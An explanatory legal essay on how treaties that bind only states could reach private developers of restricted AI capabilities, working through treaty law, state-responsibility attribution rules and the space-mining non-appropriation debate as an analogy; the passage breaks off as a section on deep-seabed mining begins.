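# Treaties that bind only states and private development of restricted AI capabilities

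## What a treaty binds and how its duties reach a company

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. States have used treaties to ban chemical weapons, control nuclear material and settle who may mine the deep seabed. Researchers and campaigners now propose treaties that would limit artificial intelligence (AI). A treaty does not by itself oblige a company to do anything, and this old problem is acute for AI because private companies build the most capable systems. An AI treaty's effect would depend on what each government had promised to do about the companies within its reach, and on whether it kept that promise.

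Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, plans to train a new model. It is incorporated in a state party (a state that has accepted the treaty and must obey it). The treaty sets a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that may go into training before a rule applies, and the planned run exceeds it. The company pays for the chips and electricity itself, and no ministry has asked for the model. It is not obvious whether anyone would break the treaty by starting the run, and small changes to the facts change the answer.

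### The state as party, the company as subject of national law

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which dates from 1969 and entered into force in 1980, sets out the general rules on treaties. According to LegaCarta's treaty database entry on the Convention, it codifies established customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do and regard as obligatory. This has some practical importance because the United States, home to several frontier developers, signed the Convention but never ratified it, so the rules apply there mostly as custom.

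Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, which must perform it in good faith. A party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed it need only refrain, under Article 18, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state can end this duty by making clear that it will not join.

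Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its national law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If the home state's parliament never passes a statute against oversized training runs, the state is still in breach. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the third state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Article 38 recognizes that a treaty rule can also bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, but nobody drafting an AI treaty could count on that happening in time.

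A company can sign a contract with a government or publish a pledge, but it cannot join a treaty of this kind. The treaty's duties normally reach it through implementing legislation, which is national law that turns them into rules a company must obey, with an offence, a penalty and usually some authority to check compliance. Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions without such a statute, and American law has its own rules on this. Even so, a provision addressed to "States Parties" gives a judge little to apply against a private firm.

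The home state can therefore breach the treaty even when the company has violated no national law. A company can also break national law without putting its home state in breach, if the state has passed an adequate statute and enforced it in good faith.

### Five forms of clause

The wording of the treaty's central promise determines how much of this second step a state must take. The sample wordings below were invented to fit the test case.

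| Form of clause | Sample wording | Position of the company |
|---|---|---|
| State-only prohibition | "Each State Party undertakes not to train an AI system above the threshold." | Free to go ahead, unless its act counts as the state's own |
| Prohibit and prevent | "Each State Party shall prohibit and prevent such training by persons under its jurisdiction." | The home state must outlaw the run and act to stop it |
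| Authorise and supervise | "Such training by private actors shall require authorisation and continuing supervision by the State Party concerned." | Needs a licence, which the home state may grant |
| No person may act | "No State or person shall train an AI system above the threshold." | The ban covers the company, but somebody still has to enforce it |
| Party's choice | "Each State Party shall apply these rules to its authorities and decide how to address private actors." | Depends on what the home state decides |

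A state-only prohibition forbids states to do something but does not cover private actors. This makes sense while only governments can afford the activity, but it works poorly once companies can afford it too.

A duty to "prohibit and prevent" has two parts. The state must pass a law prohibiting the conduct, and anyone can check whether it has. It must also take measures to prevent conduct it does not fully control, and courts tend to judge this by due diligence, a standard of reasonable effort. The phrase "under its jurisdiction" is ambiguous and may mean people on the state's territory, companies incorporated there, or both.

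An authorise-and-supervise clause makes a government responsible for its decision without telling it what to decide. The home state could license the run in the test case, supervise it closely and fully comply with the clause. The clause can therefore limit capability only alongside a rule that sets out what no authority may approve.

A "no person may act" clause is the strongest statement of what is forbidden, but it does not make the company a party to the treaty. Unless national judges can apply the clause directly or the treaty creates its own court, the ban will reach the company only through a national statute, as it would under a prohibit-and-prevent clause. International criminal law does hold individuals directly liable, but it took special courts to enforce that liability, and the International Criminal Court does not try companies.

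Drafters use the party's-choice form when states want a treaty but cannot agree on business regulation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is one example. *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a report from the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, describes the convention as covering public bodies and the private companies that work with AI on their behalf, with separate, looser provisions for risks from other business. A developer training a model for its own purposes would fall under those looser provisions.

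### Three ways round

When a prohibition binds only states, a state may be tempted to delegate by authorising, paying or encouraging a private actor to do what the state has promised not to do itself. In the test case, the home state could cancel its own training project, give the company a grant and cheap electricity, and buy access to the finished model.

The duty of good faith may narrow this loophole. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to perform treaties in good faith, and Article 31 requires them to interpret treaties in good faith, in light of each treaty's object and purpose. A tribunal might well conclude that a state that orders a forbidden model from a contractor has breached the treaty. That argument is much weaker in the test case, where the state merely knows about a training run that the company wanted anyway. Good faith alone probably does not turn a promise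 not to train into a duty to stop others from training.

Even a well-drafted treaty clause fails if national law is missing or weak. Suppose the treaty obliges the home state to prohibit and prevent development of a restricted capability. The state might ratify the treaty but pass no statute, or pass one whose fines are trivial compared with the model's value. The statute might also cover only models offered to customers, and so miss internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within the company. Other parties can complain, and Article 27 bars the home state from using its national law as an excuse, but neither stops the training run, which may finish in months while the dispute between governments may take years.

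The last route is to move the work to a state that has not accepted the treaty, by renting a data centre or founding a subsidiary there. Under Article 34, the treaty does not bind that state. Article 29 makes a treaty binding on each party for its entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise, but it does not settle how far a given clause applies to a company's work abroad. A clause that expressly covers the parties' own companies wherever they operate would help, since a state can legislate for firms incorporated under its law. But the home state could not send inspectors into the host country without permission, and it would lose its legal link to the company if the whole company reincorporated abroad.

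### When a company's act counts as the state's own

Delegation matters largely because international law does not treat everything a company does as the act of its home state. The rules that determine which acts count as a state's are called rules of attribution. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but they carry authority. International courts, tribunals and other legal bodies had cited them and their commentary 154 times by 2012, according to Maddocks in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*.

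The Commission considered and rejected a broad rule under which a state would answer for every person or corporation linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. It wrote that international law avoids this, partly to limit responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. The link in the test case is incorporation, which is not enough to make the state responsible, because the conduct of private persons is "not as such attributable to the State". Four of the articles contain the exceptions that matter most for a company.

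Article 4 covers the organs of the state: ministries, parliaments, courts, armies, and regional and local government. The commentary cites a decree that the region of Sicily issued in 1947. A Franco-Italian commission held that Italy was responsible for implementing its peace treaty even in Sicily, whatever autonomy the region had under Italian law. A state is responsible for an organ's conduct even if that conduct looks commercial. A national laboratory that trained a model above the threshold would therefore breach a state-only prohibition even if it meant to sell the result. A government also cannot avoid responsibility by declaring in its own statutes that a body that functions as an organ is something else.

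Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but hold some governmental authority under national law. Private security firms that guard prisons are the standard example. Such a body's conduct is attributed to the state only when it is exercising that authority. When a railway company has police powers, its policing counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. Similarly, if a government gave an AI developer the power to inspect other firms' training runs, the developer's decisions as inspector would be the state's conduct, but its own commercial training would not. Maddocks cautions that the practical reach of Article 5 remains unclear, mainly because nobody has settled which activities are governmental. A government might argue both sides of that question about AI.

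Article 8 covers private persons who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The leading example is Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, an armed group fighting the Nicaraguan government. The International Court of Justice found the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support. It refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct, despite heavy American subsidies and the group's great dependence on the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place.

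A later tribunal, in the *Tadić* case arising from the wars in Yugoslavia, preferred a looser test of "overall control". The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different kind of question, about individual criminal responsibility and the law applicable to an armed conflict. The choice between the tests may matter less for AI than it seems, because even overall control required a state to help plan and supervise a group's operations, as well as finance and equip it. A government that gave the company only money and chips would meet neither test.

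State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. The commentary describes a state-owned oil company that seized property. The seizure was not the state's act, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. So a government could hold shares in a frontier developer without the developer's training runs becoming government conduct. If the government used those shares to get a particular model built, building that model would count as its conduct.

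Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court held that the continuing detention of the hostages became an act of Iran once the Iranian state had formally approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The Commission distinguishes adoption from mere approval, since governments often approve of conduct without taking responsibility for it. A government would have to identify the conduct and clearly and unequivocally make it its own. A president's praise for the company's new model would not make the training run a state act.

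Under these rules, a licence alone does not usually make a company's act the state's own. For Article 5 to apply, national law must authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. The Commission adds that "it is not enough that it permits activity" as part of general regulation, so a driving licence, for example, does not make a motorist an agent of the state. The commentary on Article 8 speaks of attributing conduct "in fact authorized" by the state, but its examples are people whom the authorities recruit or instigate to act for them, such as auxiliaries or "volunteers" sent into a neighbouring country. A training licence is normally granted at the company's request. If the government had requested the training and used the licence to formalise an order, Article 8 could apply.

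Granting the licence, by contrast, is the state's own act under Article 4, because the official who signs it is a state organ. Whether it breaches the treaty depends on the clause. If the clause only prohibits states from training, the state can credibly argue that it has complied, because licensing is not training. Under a duty to prohibit and prevent training, granting the licence is a plain breach, and no one has to prove that the government controlled the company. Giving the company grants or lending it public computers is likewise always state conduct, and a clause that also forbids parties to assist or fund the activity would cover both.

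A treaty can also replace the general rules with its own. The Commission's restrictive list applies when states have not made a specific undertaking, and the Outer Space Treaty contains a well-known one. Durkee (2019) explains in *Interstitial Space Law* that the treaty classes private missions as national missions for which the home nation bears responsibility. A similar provision in an AI treaty would make the home state responsible for the company's training run, whether or not the state had instructed or controlled the company. Drafters would also have to make clear that the prohibition covered such runs, since lawyers still dispute whether the space treaty's ban on appropriation applies to companies.

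Finally, a state may be responsible for failing to act even when the private conduct is not attributable to it. The Court found against Iran on that ground for the days before Iran endorsed the embassy seizure, because it had not done enough to prevent or end the seizure. How much a state must do depends on the duty it owes, so for AI the question is which duties exist.

### Restricted AI capability and the missing treaty

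A restricted AI capability is an AI ability, or a way of building one, that a treaty or law forbids or limits. Examples include training above a compute threshold, a model's ability to break into protected computer networks without human direction, and a system's ability to design and train its own successor with no person in charge of the work. They pose different problems for drafters. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but may have to test the trained model to learn that it can carry out cyberattacks. A system that builds its successor might do so entirely within the company, where a rule about products on the market would not apply.

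In early December 2026, no treaty in force limits how capable a general AI system (one that handles many kinds of task) may be.

The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe convention, which Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) identify in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* as the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. They also find that no international framework, including this one, specifically addresses the risk of human extinction. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* lists duties to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, to provide oversight, and to tell users when a machine has generated what they see, all of which a company could meet with a model of any size.

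Its membership is also not yet settled. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* lists the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel among the signatories, but as Article 18 shows, signing commits a state to much less than joining does. The European Parliament voted 455 to 101 for the European Union to join, though Sud.ua noted that the Council of the EU still had to give final approval. Even if all of them joined, the text would still contain no capability limit.

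Weapons talks have not produced a treaty on AI capabilities either. On 21 November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva ended without binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed negotiating a rule book, but the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The rule book would have covered machines that kill without human control, a narrower subject than the capability of general models.

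There have been appeals for international action on general models. In September 2026, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that company leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. After world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words in *Statement* and asked for practical solutions. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers to set red lines for frontier AI, with a June 2027 summit in Geneva in mind. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay dated 3 December, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now that China and the United States will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of development, and proposes an international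 standards body instead.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI development, even without a new treaty. They derive it from the right to life together with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against grave harm. They concede, however, that the principle's legal contours remain in dispute. Even if they are right, the duty falls on states and sets no numerical limit, so the company in the test case could not learn from it how large a run it may start.

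Nobody can yet observe how frontier developers behave under a capability treaty, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Treaties on space, the seabed, chemicals and nuclear material show how comparable clauses have affected companies, although a chemical plant or a mine is easier to find than software. Draft AI treaties contain the wording their supporters want states to accept, but no government has yet had to carry it out. National laws bind developers today, but only within each state's jurisdiction, and a legislature that has promised nothing to other states can repeal them on its own.

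## Space resources: companies and the ban on national appropriation

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains the best-known example of a ban whose wording seems to apply only to governments. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it within ten years of Sputnik, while they were racing to the Moon, and they meant it to keep territorial claims and military bases out of space. Commercial mining was not a concern at the time. By 2019, according to Durkee, the treaty bound 107 states, including all the principal space powers, and companies in several of them were raising money to mine the Moon and the asteroids. Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether those companies may keep what they mine.

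Article II forbids "national appropriation" anywhere in outer space, and it expressly covers the Moon and other celestial bodies. A state may not appropriate them by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or "by any other means". Article VI makes each state party responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. The state must ensure that all these activities conform to the treaty, and it must authorise and continually supervise those of non-governmental entities.

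### The loophole argument

Set out in steps, the argument for a loophole runs as follows.

1. Article II forbids national appropriation.
2. A company is not a nation, so what it takes for itself is not national appropriation.
3. Nothing else in the treaty forbids a company to appropriate.
4. A company may therefore appropriate part of the Moon or an asteroid.

Nobody seriously disputes that Article II binds the spacefaring parties, and most commentators think the ban has also become customary law and so binds even states outside the treaty. The dispute is over whether a company's taking is "national", and a company can find some real support in the text for saying it is not. Article II refers to claims of sovereignty, which only a nation can make, and to "occupation", which recalls an old doctrine under which states acquired territory. The drafters also knew that private bodies might operate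 in space, because they provided for them in Article VI, but they did not name them in Article II. A mining company could argue that this omission was deliberate.

Article VI also provides the best answer, because it counts the activities of non-governmental entities among a state's national activities. If "national" has the same meaning in Article II, a company that appropriates a crater has carried out a national appropriation. To argue otherwise, the company would have to explain why the word is narrower in Article II than in Article VI. It could say that Article II is about sovereignty, while Article VI is about who is responsible for a mission. But Article II ends with "or by any other means", which suggests that the drafters did not want anyone to avoid the ban by using a method they had not listed.

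Article VI requires states to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space and to make sure those activities conform to the treaty. But if the treaty forbids only states to appropriate, a company that appropriates for itself does not breach it. Article VI therefore does not extend the ban to companies, which are covered only if "national" already includes them. No company can properly mine the Moon without a state's authorisation, which is the state's own act, so the state cannot claim to be uninvolved.

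Another reply is that possession alone would not make a company the owner of part of the Moon. The company would also need courts to uphold its ownership against rivals, and states run the courts. If a state cannot own the ground, it has no title to pass on to a company. If it recognises the company's claim anyway, it has arguably appropriated the ground by "other means". The space lawyer Leslie Tennen, whom Durkee cites, takes this view of state recognition. According to a report of the International Law Association's 1970 conference, which Durkee also cites, the drafters did not mean to let private entities circumvent the ban by appropriating areas of the Moon.

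These replies mostly close the loophole for claims to land. A company that sold plots on the Moon would be selling ownership that no government could lawfully confirm. The replies are weaker against a company that claims only the material it has dug up. National courts will protect a fishing company's ownership of the fish it catches on the high seas, even though no state owns those waters.

### Claiming the ore and leaving the ground

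Governments that favour space mining maintain that extracting a resource is not appropriating territory, because the miner does not claim the ground. On this view, the ban does not cover mining by anyone, whether a company or a space agency. These governments mostly do not rely on the loophole argument, which would exempt only private actors.

The textual case starts from the word "use". The preamble and several articles of the treaty provide for the "exploration and use" of outer space, and Article I makes both free to all states. The treaty does not define "use", but the word must mean something different from "exploration", so states and their companies must be able to use space resources in some way. Tennen develops this into a theory of "enterprise rights", meaning a right to do business in a place without owning it. Ranchers graze cattle on leased land, loggers cut timber in forests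 they do not own, and oil companies work from offshore platforms. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the rancher has a lease from a landowner and the oil company has permission from a coastal state, while Article II leaves nobody able to grant either on the Moon.

Opponents point out that Article I also requires exploration and use to be for the benefit and in the interests of all countries. They infer that "use" means scientific use, from which everyone can gain, and excludes commercial profit. Article II prohibits national appropriation by means of "use", so using a thing cannot by itself make it the user's territory.

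Extracted resources can also be hard to distinguish from territory in practice. A scoop of lunar soil is easy to tell apart from the ground it came from, but digging up the whole of a small asteroid leaves no ground behind. Mining companies also need room to work. At a Senate hearing in 2017, the president of Bigelow Aerospace, an American space company, said that mining firms were asking to own what they extracted and not the property itself, but that they needed "some security of a geographical definition". A company with exclusive use of a site for thirty years would have much of what a landowner has, even if its licence did not describe this as ownership.

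The treaty's wording alone does not settle the dispute, so what states have done since 1967 matters more than usual. The states that favour mining have been especially active in that time.

### Four national laws, the Artemis Accords and a purchase of soil

The United States moved first, after companies had pressed for legal certainty. The U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles American citizens, including companies organised under American law, to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" any asteroid resource or space resource they obtain through commercial recovery. The act also states that the United States does not assert sovereignty, exclusive rights or jurisdiction over any celestial body, or ownership of one. Together, the two provisions put into statute the argument that a company can own the ore it extracts without anyone owning the asteroid.

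The entitlement applies only if the company obtained the resource in accordance with applicable law, including the international obligations of the United States. Durkee notes that this condition may leave the entitlement without effect, because no company could ever meet it if the Outer Space Treaty prohibits commercial mining. The act therefore encouraged investors without fully committing Congress on whether the treaty permits mining, which was the question that worried them. Durkee treats the act as some evidence that the United States reads the treaty to permit mining, but not as an unambiguous statement of that view.

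Luxembourg's 2017 law is blunter, declaring that space resources are "capable of being appropriated". It requires ministerial authorisation, with risk assessments, regular audits and fees. The country also invested public money in Planetary Resources, an American firm that planned to extract water and later platinum from asteroids. Another American asteroid company, Deep Space Industries, set up its European headquarters in Luxembourg.

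Until December 2019, these were the only two states with such laws. That month the United Arab Emirates adopted a space law that requires permits for extracting and trading space resources. Japan followed in 2021. Under the Japanese act, a company with a government-approved plan owns the resources it extracts under that plan once it takes possession of them with the intention of owning them. All four states require miners to have some form of government approval, so they can argue that they comply with Article VI, and none of them claims any territory.

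The Artemis Accords extended the same position from national law to diplomacy. The United States launched them in October 2020 with seven other countries, including Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. They are a political statement of principles for civil space exploration and are not legally binding. In Section 10, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction would be appropriation, but the Accords do not describe such a case. By April 2026, 61 countries had signed, according to a statement in United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of a meeting of the UN's space law subcommittee. The speaker, evidently the American delegate, added that the existing legal framework was effective and needed no further binding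 agreements.

In December 2020 NASA, the American space agency, awarded four contracts to buy lunar soil. It agreed to pay one dollar to Lunar Outpost, 15,000 dollars to Masten Space Systems, and 5,000 dollars each to the Japanese company ispace and its European subsidiary. Each seller was to collect a little soil anywhere on the Moon, photograph it and transfer ownership to NASA there, without bringing it back to Earth. NASA was therefore very unlikely to want the soil for research, and its leadership openly presented the purchases as a precedent. A buyer who pays for something accepts that the seller owned it, so each completed sale would put the United States on record as treating a company's lunar soil as private property.

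The contracts have not yet led to a delivery that would set the precedent. Masten went bankrupt in 2022. The ispace landers crashed in 2023 and 2025, and the spacecraft carrying Lunar Outpost's rover tipped over on landing in 2025 before the rover could get out. The contracts are still evidence of what the United States believes the treaty allows, because its government signed them.

### The objections of Russia and other states

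These steps met resistance in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). In a 2016 paper submitted to the committee, Russia accused the United States of "total disrespect for international law order" over the 2015 act and the American approach to the Moon's natural resources. American delegates replied in the committee's Legal Subcommittee that such national legislation was consistent with the Outer Space Treaty and with half a century of practice under it.

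The appeal to practice has some support. American astronauts and Soviet probes brought lunar rock back to Earth, and both governments treated it as theirs. But they took small research samples, which even the narrow reading of "use" allows. This practice shows that a state may keep a rock it has studied, but it is weak evidence on the larger question of whether a company may sell ice by the tonne.

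Other governments have objected more gently. According to the UN transcript, the Dominican Republic told the Legal Subcommittee in 2025 that states must uphold the principle of non-appropriation and that the UN treaties must guide debate on the use of space resources. Such a statement does not call extraction illegal, but it makes it harder to claim later that all members had accepted the American reading.

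### Attributed lawmaking

Durkee asks whether the companies themselves might be changing the law. Her theory of "attributed lawmaking" combines the rules of attribution with the rules on how practice shapes international law, which lawyers usually treat separately.

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter takes account of how the parties have applied a treaty since they made it, to the extent that this practice shows they agree on its meaning. Under Article 32, practice that not all the parties share can help to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. Customary law also develops from practice. In each case, the practice must be that of states. On the conventional view, a company can act on its own reading of a treaty for decades without its conduct counting as practice.

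Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes private missions national activities, so Durkee argues that they also count as the home state's practice under the treaty. If a company extracted lunar ice and sold it, the sale would then be evidence of how its home state applies Article II's ban on national appropriation.

The state may then pass a law that supports the company, forbid the company's plans, or do nothing. The first two responses are ordinary state practice, and Durkee's theory concerns the third. She argues that a state that is responsible for an activity and lets it continue has implicitly accepted it, and that what the company did and claimed to be entitled to do shows which legal rule the state has accepted. The silence of other states can also count. In her hypothetical example, China builds up its own presence in space without objecting to the American position, and its silence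 helps to strengthen the rule that American companies want.

Such practice could accumulate until "appropriation" in Article II no longer covers resource extraction, or until a customary rule permitting extraction fills the gap in the treaty. The companies would then have helped make the law without voting on it or taking part in negotiations.

Durkee supports the argument with what companies told Congress in 2017 about the treaty's meaning. The head of Moon Express, an American company, said a planned expedition would bring back lunar samples and so prove both the technology and the "legal premise" of private ownership. A director of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, urged the State Department to explain "our interpretation of the treaty" to other governments. John Thornton, who ran the lunar delivery company Astrobotic, was pleased that Luxembourg agreed with "the norms that the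 United States is creating". The word "creating" suggests that the treaty did not already contain those norms.

Critics of the loophole and Durkee both rely on Article VI to treat a company's taking as national. The critics conclude that the taking is therefore forbidden, while Durkee concludes that it can help to change what is forbidden. On her account, a state that accepts responsibility for its companies may also be letting them exercise its power to make law.

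She describes a second mechanism that works even if one rejects the doctrine. Companies act as though their preferred rule were already law, and governments then have to respond to an existing business. If mining turned out to violate Article II, the home state would have to make its companies stop and might have to give assurances that they would not start again. This becomes harder with every round of investment. By 2019 ispace alone had raised 95 million dollars and secured space on rockets. A government facing investors, employees and suppliers has a strong reason to conclude that the treaty has always allowed mining.

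Durkee does not think that private practice has settled the question of space mining. Establishing an agreed interpretation under Article 31 would require showing at least tacit agreement among all 107 parties, which she calls a high threshold. Practice by fewer states can help under Article 32, but when she wrote, only a few states had companies in the business, which was at an early stage. The first privately funded mission to the Moon, the Israeli lander Beresheet, had crashed in 2019, and Planetary Resources had run short of money in 2018.

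She also accepts that a government's silence is ambiguous. The government may believe its companies are acting lawfully, or it may simply not want to enforce the treaty. She concedes that treating inaction as legal belief "is a reach", since it assumes good faith. States can defeat the argument at any time by objecting, legislating or making a new agreement. Space is also unusual because the treaty itself settles the question of attribution, whereas in other fields a lawyer would first have to satisfy the general rules of attribution.

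Durkee's step from state responsibility to state practice can also be challenged. A state can accept responsibility for a company's conduct without endorsing the company's view of what the treaty allows. The International Law Commission has concluded that conduct by non-state actors does not count as subsequent practice when interpreting a treaty. Durkee answers that the Commission meant purely private conduct, not conduct that the law attributes to a state. Her reading is plausible, but she cites no tribunal that has adopted it.

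Events since 2019 have made the theory less necessary in the states that matter most. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have legislated and signed the Accords, and the United States has also offered to buy the soil. On the most conventional view, all of this is state practice. Russia has objected, which is an obstacle to any claim that the parties agree. Companies may have prompted much of this activity, but the governments have now taken positions of their own instead of staying silent.

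### Why the Moon Agreement has not settled the matter

The ban on ownership in the Moon Agreement of 1979 expressly covers companies. The agreement, which also applies to the other celestial bodies of the solar system, provides that neither the surface nor the subsurface of the Moon, nor "natural resources in place", shall become the property of any state, non-governmental entity or natural person. It declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and provides for a future international regime to manage the resources and share the benefits equitably among the parties.

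The agreement entered into force in 1984 but had only eighteen parties in 2019, none of which Durkee regards as spacefaring. Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn, and India signed but did not ratify. The agreement does not bind states that have not joined, so a company in the United States or Luxembourg can disregard its clause covering companies.

Some lawyers would use the 1979 agreement to interpret the 1967 treaty. They argue that it spells out what Article II already implied, and that the space powers helped negotiate it. Others point out that few states ratified the agreement, and argue that the space powers refused because they rejected its principles. The clause on companies fits both readings. The drafters may have named non-governmental entities to make an existing ban explicit, or because they knew the 1967 treaty didn't cover them.

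The wording leaves questions open even among the parties. The ban on property applies to resources "in place", and a miner could argue that ice in a tank is no longer in place. Durkee observes that the provision on equitable sharing presupposes benefits to share, and suggests that a tax on mining profits might satisfy it. Some commentators think common heritage requires an international organisation, controlled by a majority of nations, to run the mining. Others think it is enough that all nations get some share of the benefits. The parties would have to settle this in the regime they promised, which they have never established. Australia, a party to the agreement, was also one of the first signatories of the Artemis Accords, so at least one government thinks it can support both.

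### The UN draft principles

COPUOS is now trying to produce a text that both camps can accept. Its members agreed in 2021 to set up a working group. The group's mandate is to develop "initial recommended principles", according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). Under the group's five-year plan, COPUOS would approve these non-treaty principles by consensus in 2027, and the General Assembly might then adopt them in a resolution.

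*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, which Freeland and Ahmed prepared and dated 7 July 2025, has one part on which the members seemed to have a general common understanding and another on which they had none. Square brackets mark disputed words.

Principle 2 allows all states to conduct space resource activities, subject to the principles, but they must preserve free access to every area of the Moon and must not act in a way that constitutes national appropriation. Nothing in the principles may be read as authorising such appropriation. This text mostly repeats Articles I and II of the treaty, but the bracketed additions would go further. One would extend the ban to conduct that constitutes appropriation "directly or indirectly", and another to conduct that "purports" to constitute it. The word "indirectly" could matter a good deal for companies, because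 critics could argue that a state which recognises its company's claim has appropriated through the company. A third addition would specify that the ban covers "any part of" outer space, which a critic of mining could apply to a shipment of ore.

The central dispute is over provision 2(E), which follows the Artemis Accords almost word for word in stating that the extraction of space resources does not inherently constitute national appropriation under Article II. One bracketed change would extend the provision to the utilisation of resources, and another would make it subject to the ban on appropriation in the rest of Principle 2. With the second change, extraction would be permissible unless it is appropriation, which would leave the dispute largely unresolved. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the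 provision was still in the part without a common understanding in the draft of 15 October 2025.

Principle 9 deals with companies and has been less contentious. It repeats the rule that states are responsible for national activities in space, whoever conducts them, and adds detail that the treaty lacks. Before a non-governmental entity begins an activity, the appropriate state must have a mechanism for comprehensive review, consider the activity in light of the principles, and authorise it. The state must then supervise the activity for as long as it continues. The bracketed text concerns how demanding these requirements should be. Some members want to require an environmental impact assessment, or to have states consider ethics, cultural heritage and the concerns of indigenous peoples. Another bracketed passage would weaken the duty to supervise to a duty to take "all necessary measures"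 to supervise.

The members broadly agree that a state must license a space mining company, but disagree about whether the company may own what it mines. Other proposals are also unresolved. One would let states declare temporary safety zones around a mining site, which would give the miner some of the geographical security that Bigelow's president had asked for. Another would require states to avoid destroying a celestial body to extract its resources. A member of the working group has also proposed a special international body to ensure compliance, which would take over part of the decision from the licensing state.

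The principles remain unfinished in late 2026. Steven Freeland, who chairs the group, reported in April that members would go through the text step by step and try to reach consensus by 2027. According to the United Nations transcript of his report, a consolidated draft was due in all the official languages by early September. The group planned to discuss it first on 24 September, then hold up to five more meetings before the next session of the Legal Subcommittee.

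COPUOS, the committee above the group, failed to adopt its annual report in June 2026, which left it and its subcommittees without an agreed agenda for 2027, according to Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*. Italy, which holds the chair, was to seek agreement on an agenda by October. Earlier in the year, members had disagreed even over whether UN documents should keep using the phrase "developing countries", so agreement on 2(E) may take a long time. The committee's 110 member states decide only by consensus, and any one of them can block a settlement. Meanwhile the national laws remain in force, and a company with a licence does not have to wait for the committee to agree.

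An AI treaty modelled on Article VI would treat the frontier developer in the test case much like a lunar mining company. The developer's home state would have to authorise the training run and supervise it throughout. Even if the treaty also banned companies from training above a compute threshold, the state could copy the American statute of 2015. Its parliament might declare that the state claimed no right to train forbidden systems, and then provide that combining several smaller models, or training an existing model much further, "does not inherently constitute" training above the threshold. Every licence would then comply with the treaty as the home state interpreted it. If other parties did not object to the first few licences, the developer could cite their silence and the money it had since invested, and the narrower definition would become harder to overturn each year. Drafters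 could guard against this by defining the forbidden act in the treaty itself, with a rule for adding up the computation used in successive runs, and by having someone other than the licensing state settle doubtful cases.

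## Deep-seabed mining: a ban that names private persons and a state outside the treaty

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea governs "the Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Parts of it, above all the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, hold polymetallic nodules, lumps of mineral containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Article 136 declares the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 bars states from claiming sovereignty there and adds: "nor shall any State or natural or juridical person appropriate any part thereof". A juridical person is a body, such as a company, that the law treats as a person. A seabed miner therefore cannot argue, as a lunar miner can under the Outer Space Treaty, that the ban covers only nations.

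Article 137 also covers ore after it has been mined. In the convention, "resources" are deposits still in the seabed, and they become "minerals" once recovered. No state or person may claim, acquire or exercise rights over recovered minerals except as Part XI allows, and nobody may recognise rights acquired in any other way. The Moon Agreement's ban on property, by contrast, covers only resources "in place".

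Under the convention, a sponsoring state and an international body together apply this ban to companies.

### What a sponsoring state must do

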